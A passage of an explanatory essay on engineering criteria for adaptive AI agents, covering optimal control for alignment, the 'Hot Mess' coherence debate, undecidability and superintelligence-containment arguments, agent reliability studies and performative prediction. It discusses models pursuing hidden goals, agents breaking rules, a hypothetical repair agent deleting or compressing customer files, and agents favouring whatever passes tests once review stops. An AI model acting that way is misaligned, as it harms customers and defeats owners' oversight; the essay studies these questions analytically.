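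The opponent in this proof penalizes a single mistake forever. If the opponent instead reacts only to the agent's last m choices, Arora and colleagues show that the agent can recover a guarantee by repeating each choice for a batch of rounds and learning only from the batch's average loss. The guarantee is weak at first: for EXP3 with ten options and an opponent that remembers one earlier choice, their regret bound is at best about 0.48 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.10 over a million. An agent can therefore learn to do well in a world that reacts to it, provided that its past choices eventually stop affecting that world. Later learning cannot make up for a mistake with permanent effects, such as deleting a customer's only copy of some data.

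### Robust yet fragile

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle argued around 1999 that many complex systems are products of optimisation, by engineers or by natural selection, whereas complexity researchers tend to contrast optimal design with evolution and self-organisation. Carlson and Doyle called the result highly optimized tolerance. Such systems withstand the disturbances they were optimised for and are fragile to others.

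Their standard example is a forest with firebreaks, and a small version shows the tradeoff. A forest has a northern and a southern half of 100 hectares each. The forester can create eight compartments in all, and a spark burns the compartment it lands in. If nine sparks in ten land in the north, the optimal plan is six compartments there and two in the south, which loses 20 hectares per fire on average. An even division loses 25. If the weather then changes and nine sparks in ten land in the south, the first plan loses an average of 47 hectares per fire, while the even one still loses 25. Even before the change, the worst fire under the first plan burned 50 hectares, twice as much as under the even plan.

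In the slides *Complex Networks*, Doyle (2006) describes robust yet fragile systems as ones that work most of the time and occasionally fail catastrophically. Doyle distinguishes two kinds of complexity. Emergent complexity comes from small models with unpredictable results, such as the Mandelbrot set, a fractal generated by a one-line formula. Organised complexity comes from very large designs with reliable results, such as a car with cruise control, anti-lock brakes and air bags. Doyle accuses complexity research of treating organised complexity as if it were emergent, and calls its theories of the internet "wildly wrong".

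Minai, Braha and Bar-Yam concede part of this in their 2006 chapter by leaving foreseeable tasks, such as designing cars, to the classical process. Doyle also concedes a point, warning in the slides that people might build ever more incomprehensible systems that eventually "fail completely yet cryptically", a fear the critics share. The two sides disagree mainly about the remedy. Doyle wants engineers to find and protect each fragility, which presupposes that they can find it before it matters. The forester could do so because a spark could land in only two places.

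### Optimal control for alignment

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that optimal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Perrier divides AI into ten layers, from hardware up to society, and shows how two of them might interact in a linear toy model of training:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

y(t) = c·w(t) + v(t)

Here w lists the model's weights, u is the correction that training applies, and y scores a behaviour such as toxicity. The list c gives each weight's contribution to the score, and ξ and v are random noise. The cost adds the squared distance of the score from its target, the squared size of the weights and the squared size of the corrections. Engineers call this an LQG problem, for linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The optimal solution uses a Kalman filter to estimate the weights from the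 noisy scores, then applies a correction proportional to the estimate.

The toy model works for a single weight. If a unit of weight and a unit of correction are penalised equally, the optimal rule removes 62% of the estimated weight at every step. With more weights, the filter breaks down. The score reveals only one combination of them, noise makes the other combinations drift, and uncertainty about those grows forever. The steady filter that Perrier gives exists only if the noise pushes the weights along a single line. Developers could avoid this problem by reading the weights directly, since they are stored in a computer. But they cannot read c, the list of coefficients that combines the weights into the score, which is treated as known in the model. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and no fixed weighted sum would describe how its weights produce a toxic answer.

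By the 1970s engineers had proved that optimal controllers of this type have comfortable safety margins when they observe the whole state. The system stays stable even if the controller's corrections are half as strong as planned, or lag by a sixth of a cycle. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margin is guaranteed when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state.

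A counterexample with two state variables proves that a controller can be optimal for the designer's model and still be made unstable by a tiny error. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) works through it numerically. The controller keeps the system stable only if its corrections have between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times their planned strength, so an excess of less than a tenth of a per cent can make the system unstable. The longest lag it can tolerate is about 1/5000 of a cycle.

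This result, which Perrier does not cite, does not undermine the toy model with one weight. Suppose the real corrections are g times as strong as planned, and that at each step the controller removes a fraction k of the estimated weight and the filter removes a fraction l of its own error. The loop is then stable for any positive g below 1/k + 1/l. Both fractions are less than 1, so the loop stays stable even if the corrections are twice as strong as planned. But if a developer is mistaken about which way a change in the weights moves the score, the corrections will have the wrong sign and drive the score away from its target.

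This margin depends on the assumption that an uncorrected weight stays where it is. In the numerical version of Doyle's example, both of the system's natural motions grow by about a tenth at every step without correction. A trait that reinforced itself during training would behave more like those motions. Training also proceeds in discrete steps, and *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) gives an example in which an optimal controller that acts in discrete steps has almost no margin even when it observes the whole state.

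This problem also occurs in practice. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026), engineers computed optimal controllers for a detector's mirrors. Every one that beat the hand-tuned controller on both measures of performance had a poor stability margin. The engineers fixed this by limiting how much the loop could amplify disturbances in the worst case, a method from robust control.

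Perrier recommends robust control too, in reply to the objection that AI is too complex for formal methods, and describes the goal as "not perfect optimality but principled, robust performance". That goal is sensible, but it gives up much of what "optimal" implies. Perrier is less convincing on the objection that people cannot write human values down precisely enough to optimise them. Perrier replies that every method based on optimisation has this problem, which is true but does not make optimal control any better able to solve it.

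### Whether capable models err like optimisers

So far the objective has belonged to the owner. A capable agent might also pursue one of its own, and a fear in AI safety is that it would pursue the wrong one consistently and well. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in this way or just inconsistently. They gave each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

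error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if all its error is scatter.

Hägele and colleagues tested models that were current in summer 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning in every setting. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions but slightly more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. They also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. As the networks grew,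 bias shrank much faster than variance. They concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Much of the dispute is about the measure itself. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that a model whose errors are tiny but nearly all scatter counts as highly incoherent, even though it almost always achieves its goal. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) ran the released code on invented answers to a three-option question.

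| Nine answers to one question | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| 8 right, 1 wrong | 1.000 |
| 1 right, 8 giving the same wrong answer | 0.125 |
| 3 for each option | 0.940 |

The first two models are equally consistent, but one scores eight times as high as the other. For answers of this kind, the measure is roughly the share of answers that differ from the model's most common one, divided by the share that are wrong. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to each of five questions and is wrong one time in ten on five others. Its score is 0.09. A larger model that always answers the first five correctly and is wrong half as often on the rest scores 1, even though its answers vary less. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data for three families of open models with four other measures of inconsistency, and all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in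 every family.

This undermines the claim that larger models are less coherent, at least for the multiple-choice questions. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and coherence as inconsistent. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for what they measure, in the discussion below RobertM's critique.

The finding about long reasoning is better supported. For each question, Hägele and colleagues compared the model's longer attempts with its shorter ones. The two groups were about equally accurate, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain why the answers varied more among the longer attempts. The cause is still unknown, but *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the answers to a question look plausible than a short one can, whichever model produces it.

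A model can also answer each question consistently without optimising a single objective, because its preferences may not fit together. Graham and colleagues put 175 clear questions, many of them high-stakes, to 16 widely used models 20 times each, and the models took an average of only 1.06 distinct positions per question. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests whether a model's preferences fit together by grading a statement into tiers and comparing each tier with 30 other statements. A model with coherent values should prefer the statement more often at each higher tier. Current models passed less often than earlier work had suggested, and whether a model reasoned before answering mattered more than its size. This evidence gives little reason to think today's models optimise a single hidden objective. Lacking one doesn't make them safe, because a model can do serious harm in one episode without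 pursuing the same goal in the next.

### Asking for less than the best

Optimality is meaningless for a forest nobody manages, because the forest has no objective, but it is meaningful for an agent whose owner can state one. Engineers can also find the optimum for a bounded task such as heating a room. Nobody can establish that an agent has reached the optimum for an open-ended task, because that would require comparing the agent with every policy in every world it might meet.

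The most defensible version of the critique is that optimality is the wrong goal when the model of the world is doubtful. The forester's optimal plan and Doyle's optimal controller both gained a little performance but became much more fragile, and their designers would have done better to accept a slightly worse score. The repair agent's owner can instead set a standard that the agent must exceed by a comfortable margin, and require low regret relative to a short list of known methods. The regret requirement is useful only when the company can undo the agent's mistakes, so the agent should not learn by trial and error whether deleting a database is safe.

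## Predictability of single acts and of overall behaviour

If an owner won't let the repair agent learn by trial and error whether deleting a database is safe, the owner has to know beforehand what the agent will do. Predictability is a clear enough requirement for a thermostat, since there is only a temperature and a valve position to forecast. But the "behaviour" of an agent that writes programs and messages can mean at least four things, and a forecaster may be able to predict one but not another.

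### Four kinds of prediction

Suppose an ordinary club player sits down against a grandmaster.

| What the forecast is about | In the chess game | For the repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| The exact next act | She will move her knight to f5 | It will edit line 212 next |
| The frequency of a kind of act | She opens with the king's pawn in six games out of ten | 3% of its patches break something else |
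| A bound that behaviour will not cross | She will never move a rook diagonally | It will never write to the customer database |
| The goal that will be reached | She will win | The fault will be gone by Friday |

A club player facing a grandmaster can forecast the result but not her individual moves. If he could forecast her move in every position, he could play as well as she does. Forecasting the result takes only the two players' ratings, which are calculated from past results without any knowledge of chess. Under the usual rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect about 91% of the points from a series of games, and a player rated 800 points above can expect 99%.

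The forecast that the grandmaster will win assumes that she wants to. If she is playing her small daughter and would rather lose, the forecast fails, even though she chooses her moves just as expertly. There is little evidence that today's models pursue a single hidden objective (see the previous section), so this kind of forecast works best for tasks that somebody has assigned. It also doesn't help her opponent much, since knowing that he will lose doesn't tell him which move to guard against.

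The bound holds for a different reason, which is that software enforces it. If chess players use a website that rejects illegal moves, no rook will move diagonally, however strong the players are and whatever they want.

### When small errors double

A simple process starts with a number between 0 and 1 and, at each step, doubles it and drops any whole number in front of the decimal point. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. If a forecaster knows the starting number only to within one part in a million, that error doubles at every step. It is about a thousandth after ten steps, but after 20 it has grown by a factor of 1,048,576 and fills the whole range, so the forecast is worthless. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps. Mathematicians call this rapid growth of small errors sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

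Other forecasts about the same rule are very good. The number always stays between 0 and 1. If someone picks the starting number at random and runs the rule for 10,000 steps, there is a 95% chance that the number will be in the lower half of that range for between 49% and 51% of the steps. Some starting numbers are exceptions. For example, 1/7 leads to 2/7, 4/7 and back to 1/7, so the number is in the lower half two thirds of the time. A random choice will practically never hit such an exception.

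The most direct way to forecast a program's next act is to run a copy of it from the same state, but a copy of an agent built on a language model may act differently from the original. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) switched off the models' deliberate randomness wherever the provider allowed it, and still expected some variation between runs. One of the causes they list is the order in which a computer adds rounded numbers, which can depend on how busy the server is. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks, and everything the agent writes afterwards depends on that word.

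Learning can make averages hard to forecast as well. Suppose the repair agent knows two methods, A and B, and starts with one note recommending each. For every job it picks one of its notes at random, uses the method in the note, and adds another note recommending that method. This process is called Pólya's urn. In each copy of the agent, the share of jobs done with A eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100%. Someone who tested a thousand copies would find an average of about 50% and learn almost nothing about how often the next copy will use A. Watching that copy work is a better way to predict its long-run share. If it has used A in 70 of its first 100 jobs, there is about a 95% chance that the share will settle between 60% and 78%.

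A system is non-ergodic if the average over time for one copy can differ from the average over many copies, as it can here. Sensitive dependence on initial conditions makes single acts hard to forecast but can leave averages predictable, whereas this kind of learning makes the averages depend on each copy's history.

### What the undecidability theorems prove

Some writers go further and argue that mathematics rules out predicting advanced AI. They start from Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, where a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment*, a 2026 paper, defines an alignment property in these terms,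 as a set of acceptable behaviours. A universal verifier would be an algorithm that decides, for any program, whether its behaviour belongs to the set.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) explains informally why no such verifier can exist. If one did, someone could write a program that runs the verifier on the program's own text. The program would do nothing if the verdict were "harmful" and do harm if it were "harmless", so the verdict would be wrong either way.

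Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use a slightly different construction. Their program first runs another program, T, in isolation and then carries out an act that harms people, so it does harm only if T stops. Anyone who could always tell whether such a program does harm could also always tell whether T stops, which Turing proved impossible. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input, and conclude that total containment is impossible in principle.

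The theorem depends heavily on its definition of containment. The guard must stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise, so a guard that also stops some harmless programs does not qualify, though an owner might be satisfied with one. In the theorem's own setting, where harm is an explicit instruction, a guard could run each program in isolation for a million steps and approve it only if it finished in that time without harming anyone. This guard would never approve a harmful program, but it would reject harmless ones that are slow. Alfonseca and colleagues write that practical methods would, at best, leave an arbitrarily small error rate, which is a much milder conclusion than their title.

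*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who argue that fixed policies either let through attacks that manipulate an agent's context or are so cautious that they block legitimate requests.

Turing's theorem also concerns machines with unlimited memory. A closed program with 300 bits of memory must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2³⁰⁰ steps, so in principle one can always find out which it does. But 2³⁰⁰ is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so for real computers the obstacle is the amount of computation required. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a proof by Agarwal (2026) that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output. No known method for an NP-hard problem is fast in every case,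 and most computer scientists believe none exists. The paper rightly adds that particular systems and properties may still be easy to verify.

### Proving something about one program

The best reply to these arguments is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property, but engineers want to know about particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Engineers can also design a program to be much easier to verify.

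CSER rejects the assumption about superintelligence too, arguing that designers could build a highly capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This is less convincing for coding agents, which routinely run programs that they have just written or that strangers have published. But the owner can bound what an agent does without proving anything about the whole agent. On the chess website, a short piece of code checks every move before it reaches the board. A programmer can prove that this code blocks every illegal move, even if they know nothing about the person or machine choosing the moves.

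Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification for superintelligence because it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. That is a fair objection to verifying the whole machine, but a small checker can test whether an enormous machine's actions stay within a bound. This approach is limited because someone has to write down the bound exactly, which is possible for legal chess moves but not yet for emails that will harm a customer.

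Most software has no formal proof that it is safe. In a draft of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues (2016) point out that people run billions of such programs and are still confident "for all practical purposes" that they are safe. They doubt whether that confidence can extend to a superintelligence that adapts. This doubt is reasonable, but it rests on adaptation and a lack of experience with such machines, and the theorem does not strengthen it.

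### Whether misalignment is inevitable

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) go further in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, where they say they have proved that misalignment is inevitable in any AI general enough to run every possible program. One of their arguments uses Gödel's theorem that every sufficiently rich and consistent formal system has true statements that cannot be proved within it. But the theorem does not show that "this agent never writes to the customer database" is one of those statements.

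Their other argument, given in full in a 2025 preprint of the same work, concerns an agent that simulates some program M. The agent's outputs settle down if M stops and keep changing otherwise. No general method can determine whether a program stops, so none can determine whether such an agent settles down.

This is correct, but the result is about whether outputs settle, and an agent can settle on harmful outputs as easily as on good ones. It also cannot show that misalignment is inevitable. A property can be undecidable for a class of agents only if some of them have it and others lack it. If every sufficiently general agent were misaligned, a verifier could answer "misaligned" each time and always be right. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), a summary for the public, states the claim more carefully: perfect *guaranteed* alignment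 is impossible.

The experiments in the paper don't test the theorem. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had language models debate ten ethical topics while a provocateur tried to change their positions, and analysed 1,029 comments. The commercial models rarely changed position, while the open ones often did. Because a human expert provoked the commercial models and two other models provoked the open ones, the provocateurs may account for part of the difference. The researchers could measure how often a model changed position under provocation even though they could not predict its individual comments.

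### Complex systems and unlisted possibilities

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith argue, on grounds other than computability, that no model of a complex system such as the human brain can predict the system's behaviour reliably enough for use in technology. They reason that such systems are non-ergodic, that their behaviour depends on more than the last step or two, and that the errors of any approximate model grow exponentially. They also think that general AI would require emulating the brain, so they conclude that general AI is impossible.

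Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes an epistemic from a logical meaning of "cannot" in this argument. The book's evidence supports the epistemic claim that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems fully, but its conclusion requires the logical claim that no mathematics ever could. Turing proved such an impossibility for the halting problem, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof and rely partly on the authority of the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg. Rapaport also doubts that full models are necessary. People drive cars with very incomplete knowledge of the road, and the fair test of a self-driving car is whether it has fewer serious accidents than they do.

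Rapaport is less persuasive about the exponential errors, which he reads as a claim about how long the computation would take. They are more naturally read as a case of sensitive dependence. Sensitive dependence alone does not make overall behaviour unpredictable. Under the doubling rule, for example, errors grow exponentially, but bounds and averages remain easy to forecast. The objection about ergodicity is stronger, as the example of the agent with two methods shows, but an owner can answer part of it by observing each copy separately.

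Landgrebe and Smith also thought no one could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Language models have since made that forecast look poor. Their book also gives the critique only limited support, because it classes computers as systems that follow strict rules. In its account, the unpredictability in an agent's work comes from the people the agent deals with.

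In *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, an April 2026 interview in *Noema* magazine, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that forecasting evolution faces a more basic problem than inaccurate models, because nobody can list everything that might happen. The lungs of some early fish became swim bladders, which keep a fish level in the water, and nobody could have deduced this use from the lungs' role in breathing. Similarly, an engine block can serve as a paperweight or crack open a coconut. Without a complete list of possibilities, a forecaster cannot define a probability measure and so cannot assess risk.

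Kauffman overstates the point about deduction. Anyone who knows how heavy an engine block is and how hard a coconut is can work out what will happen when one hits the other. But nobody can think of every such interaction beforehand. For example, the repair agent might discover that a tool for compressing old logs will also compress, and then remove, a customer's files, a use its owner may never have considered.

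A forecaster can often do without a full list of possible outcomes. For example, an owner can assign probabilities to the customer's files being intact or not intact on Friday, and these two outcomes cover every possibility, including those nobody has thought of. *What is emergence after all* (2026) gives herd immunity as an example of collective behaviour that scientists can measure. In the simplest model, if each patient would infect four others in a population without immunity, an epidemic shrinks once more than three quarters of people are immune, and a forecaster can calculate this without a list of who will meet whom.

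Kauffman's objection does weaken such forecasts in one respect. The owner's estimate for the files comes from the agent's past behaviour, and a newly discovered use for a tool can suddenly change the odds. A bound is safer, because a rule that blocks all writing to those files still holds when the agent finds a use that nobody imagined. Kauffman allows for such bounds when he says that people "can guide and constrain but not command and entail".

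### Measurements of reliability

Experiments are needed to find out how predictable agents are in practice. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They sorted their twelve measures into four groups taken from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

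| Group | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran every task five times | Success varied between runs in all models |
| Robustness | Made tools fail, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with failures and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were in their finished work | Newer models' confidence matched their average success better, but often did not show which tasks had failed |
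| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules | Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over these 24 months. On the GAIA tasks, reliability hardly improved at all.

Two agents can be equally accurate but differ in consistency, so accuracy alone is not enough to predict how an agent will do on a given task. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². Suppose one agent always solves the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, while another has a 60% chance of solving each of the ten. Both are 60% accurate, but the first scores 1, and its owner soon learns which tasks to give it, while the second has a true score of 0.04. Five runs per task are too few to measure the score precisely, because an agent with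 a 50% chance of success would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Another possible explanation is that a small model that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score. Either explanation would be compatible with the multiple-choice results in the previous section, where larger models varied less, because those questions leave little room for different approaches.

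An agent's forecasts of its own success can be accurate on average and still not help its owner. If it reports 80% confidence in every repair and 80% of its repairs work, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the owner can't tell which 20% to check. To find the failures, she needs the agent to report higher confidence in the repairs that work than in those that don't. On this measure, newer models generally did better than earlier ones at customer service but not at the GAIA tasks, where some of the most recent did worse.

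When agents repeated a task, they used much the same mix of actions each time, but in a different order. An observer could therefore predict roughly how often an agent would search or open a file, but would be much worse at predicting when it would do so.

The study used two sets of tasks, each with one kind of surrounding software, and developers have since released stronger models. A newer test suggests that the gap between being usually right and always right has not closed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

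The compounding of small errors may explain that drop. A model that is right 96% of the time, and whose errors fall at random, will get four answers in a row right only 85% of the time, so the lower figure need not reflect a separate weakness. Even a small error rate therefore adds up quickly for an owner who needs every step of a job to succeed. Failures of visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers across the test. An owner could therefore expect most errors to involve pictures and keep the agent away from them, even though nobody could predict which particular answer would be wrong.

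People may also forecast badly because they expect an agent to react as a person would. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, used a test designed to reveal how people make choices, and found that agents were typically much more sensitive than people to how options were presented. Advanced reasoning models were less affected, but at a substantial extra cost. Someone who has measured how such an agent responds to each cue may find it easier to forecast than a person.

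### Which forecasts an owner needs

Predictability is meaningful for an adaptive agent because all four kinds of forecast make sense for it. The theorems show that no method can verify every program, but engineers may still be able to prove things about the particular program they have built. The critique is right about the exact next act. Predicting it is the wrong thing to ask of a capable agent, since an owner who could work out every patch in advance would hardly need the agent to write it.

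Bounds and frequencies are worth asking for. The owner can have a bound wherever she can state it as a rule and enforce it with code simple enough to verify. She has to measure a frequency, and the result describes the agent as it was at the time. If 3% of its patches broke something in March, that figure applies to the agent with the notes it had in March. Nobody can yet establish what the figure will be after it has written a hundred more notes.

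## Agents that react to control and to one another

The repair agent's failure rate can also change because of how its owner responds to it. Suppose she learns that only 3% of its patches broke something in March, when her staff were reviewing them, and decides to save money by dropping the review and merging every patch that passes the company's tests. If the agent keeps notes on which patches the company accepts, those notes will now favour whatever passes the tests, and the failure rate may no longer be 3%.

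The people in a room may react to its thermostat in this way, although the room itself does not. Suppose an engineer measures how much heat a flat loses while the tenants pay for their own heating. If the landlord then starts to pay, some tenants will open a window instead of turning the heating down. The flat will lose more heat than the engineer measured, although its walls are the same.

### The Lucas critique

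The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), gave the clearest statement of this difficulty. Economists at the time tried out policies on large statistical models, which had the same form as the engineer's state equation:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x is the policy, e is a random shock, and θ is a list of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that people spend. To compare two policies, economists substituted each one for x and kept θ fixed. But θ summarises decisions that people made while they expected the old policy. If people decide as well as they can given what they expect, a new policy that changes their expectations also changes θ.

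Lucas showed how large the resulting error can be with the example of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The economists Hall and Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits as if firms believed them to be permanent. But a government that uses a credit to bring investment forward in a slump wants firms to expect the credit to end. Lucas's figures were 14% a year for the cost of capital and 15% for wear, so without a credit, a year's use of a machine priced at 100 costs 29. A permanent credit of 10% lowers the price of both new and used machines to 90, so a year's use costs 26.10, a saving of 2.90.

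Now suppose each credit lasts one year and five years pass, on average, before the next. A firm that buys in a credit year pays 90 and owes 12.60 for capital. At the end of the year it has a machine worth 85, because new ones cost 100 again, so the year's use cost only 17.60. A firm that buys in a year without a credit runs a one-in-five risk that a new credit will cut its machine's value from 85 to 76.50, which raises its expected cost to 30.70. The temporary credit therefore saves 13.10, about 4.5 times the saving from a permanent credit, and in Lucas's model investment rises in the same proportion. In the most extreme case he considered, the factor was about seven. He expected the true factor to be somewhat smaller, since firms cannot adjust all their equipment within a year.

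A model can contain this mistake and still forecast well. In another of Lucas's examples, sellers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they partly mistake general inflation for higher demand for their own goods. Suppose each point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a per cent, and people expect 2% inflation. Years with 4% inflation will then have 1% more output than years with 2%, and a model fitted to those years will forecast the next quarter well. But if a government holds inflation at 4% to get the extra output, the gain will disappear once people expect 4%. Lucas concluded that even a good forecasting record is no evidence of what a new policy would do.

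His remedy was to model the response as well. Economists should describe a policy as a rule with parameters λ, and estimate how people's behaviour depends on them:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), e(t))

where η is a random disturbance to the policy. This resembles the way engineers handle an adaptive system by including its structure in the state, but it is harder to carry out, because someone has to know how people would respond to a rule that nobody has tried. Lucas thought this feasible only for rules that people know about and understand. Nobody, he argued, could forecast the effects of improvised and unannounced decisions with any conceivable model. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes an early use of the remedy, which simulated steady growth of the money supply on two existing models while letting expectations respond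 to the policy.

Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports that other economists used Lucas's own logic to criticize this remedy. Governments choose their rules for reasons too, so people may anticipate a change of rule just as they anticipate a tax credit. Grossman proposes modelling the policymakers' choices as well. Lucas's argument has another weakness, which is that it proves θ can change but not that it changes much. Keynesian economists looked for such shifts in the data and attributed the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s mainly to other causes.

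Critics of engineering could use Lucas's argument against an owner who assumes that an agent will behave the same way under a new rule. The argument is weaker support for the claim that engineering criteria do not apply, because Lucas kept the state equation and asked economists to add what it lacked.

### Retraining on data the model has changed

Developers of prediction software face a version of the same problem. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a bank that estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually retrain the model when the data shift, but the retrained model shifts the data again. It isn't obvious that this process ever ends.

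Suppose a program forecasts how many hours a repair will take, and programmers let the work expand to fill part of the time they are given. With a forecast of θ hours, the repair takes 10 + εθ hours. If the developers retrain the program every month on the previous month's repairs, then

θ(t+1) = 10 + εθ(t)

The table starts from a forecast of zero.

| Month | Forecast in hours if ε = 0.5 | Forecast in hours if ε = 1.2 |
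|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 259.6 |

With ε = 0.5, the forecast approaches 20 hours, and its distance from 20 halves every month. A forecast of 20 hours leads to repair times that match it, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. With ε = 1.2, each increase in the forecast lengthens repairs by 1.2 times as much, so the forecast grows without limit.

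Their theorem covers models with many parameters, and its condition uses three numbers. The first is the sensitivity, ε. If two versions of the model are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to produce the other. The other two numbers describe the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to minimise. The loss's slope changes by at most β per unit of change in the model or the data. As the model moves away from its best setting, the slope rises by at least γ per unit.

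Together these limit how far retraining can move the model. When the data shift by εd, the slope of the loss changes by at most βεd, and the model moves at most βεd/γ to bring the slope back to zero. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two versions by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, that factor is less than 1, and retraining converges to the same stable point from any starting version. The repair forecasts use squared error as the loss, so β and γ are both 2 and the threshold for ε is 1.

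If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that γ/β is also the exact threshold for a method that adjusts the model in small steps. Cutoffs cause particular trouble because a tiny change in a prediction can have a large effect. Suppose a school helps every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below one half, and students graduate if and only if they get help. If the model predicts that students will fail, the school helps them and they graduate. The retrained model then predicts that they will graduate, so the school withdraws the help and they fail. The predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) cites evidence of a milder effect in Wisconsin's public schools, where students' likelihood of graduating jumps at such a cutoff.

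Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender, using real records of 18,357 people but programming how the applicants reacted. Applicants could alter three of their ten recorded features, such as how many lines of credit they had open. Retraining settled within a few rounds if they reacted weakly and failed to settle if they reacted strongly. The gradual method settled at low sensitivities, even though none of those sensitivities met the condition in the original theorem. A designer who insisted on that condition would therefore have rejected some systems that work.

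A stable model is not necessarily a good one. The repair program is perfectly accurate when it forecasts 20 hours, yet the programmers then take twice as long as they would with a forecast of zero. The most accurate model does not have to be stable either. In a case adapted from the paper, an event has a 70% chance of happening, plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 72.2%, because making that forecast also makes the true chance 72.2%. But a forecast of 75%, which makes the true chance 72.5%, has a slightly smaller average squared error. The higher forecast makes the event a little less uncertain, which reduces the error by more than the gap between the forecast and the true chance adds to it.

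The theorem can guide work on agents built on language models, but it does not guarantee results for them, because it requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere in the model's weights, and a neural network's loss does not. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes that requirement but makes a stronger assumption about sensitivity. A harder problem is that Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model produces the same data every time someone deploys it. Borrowers who have learned how a lender's model works, or agents with a memory, may react differently the second time.

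### Learners facing learners

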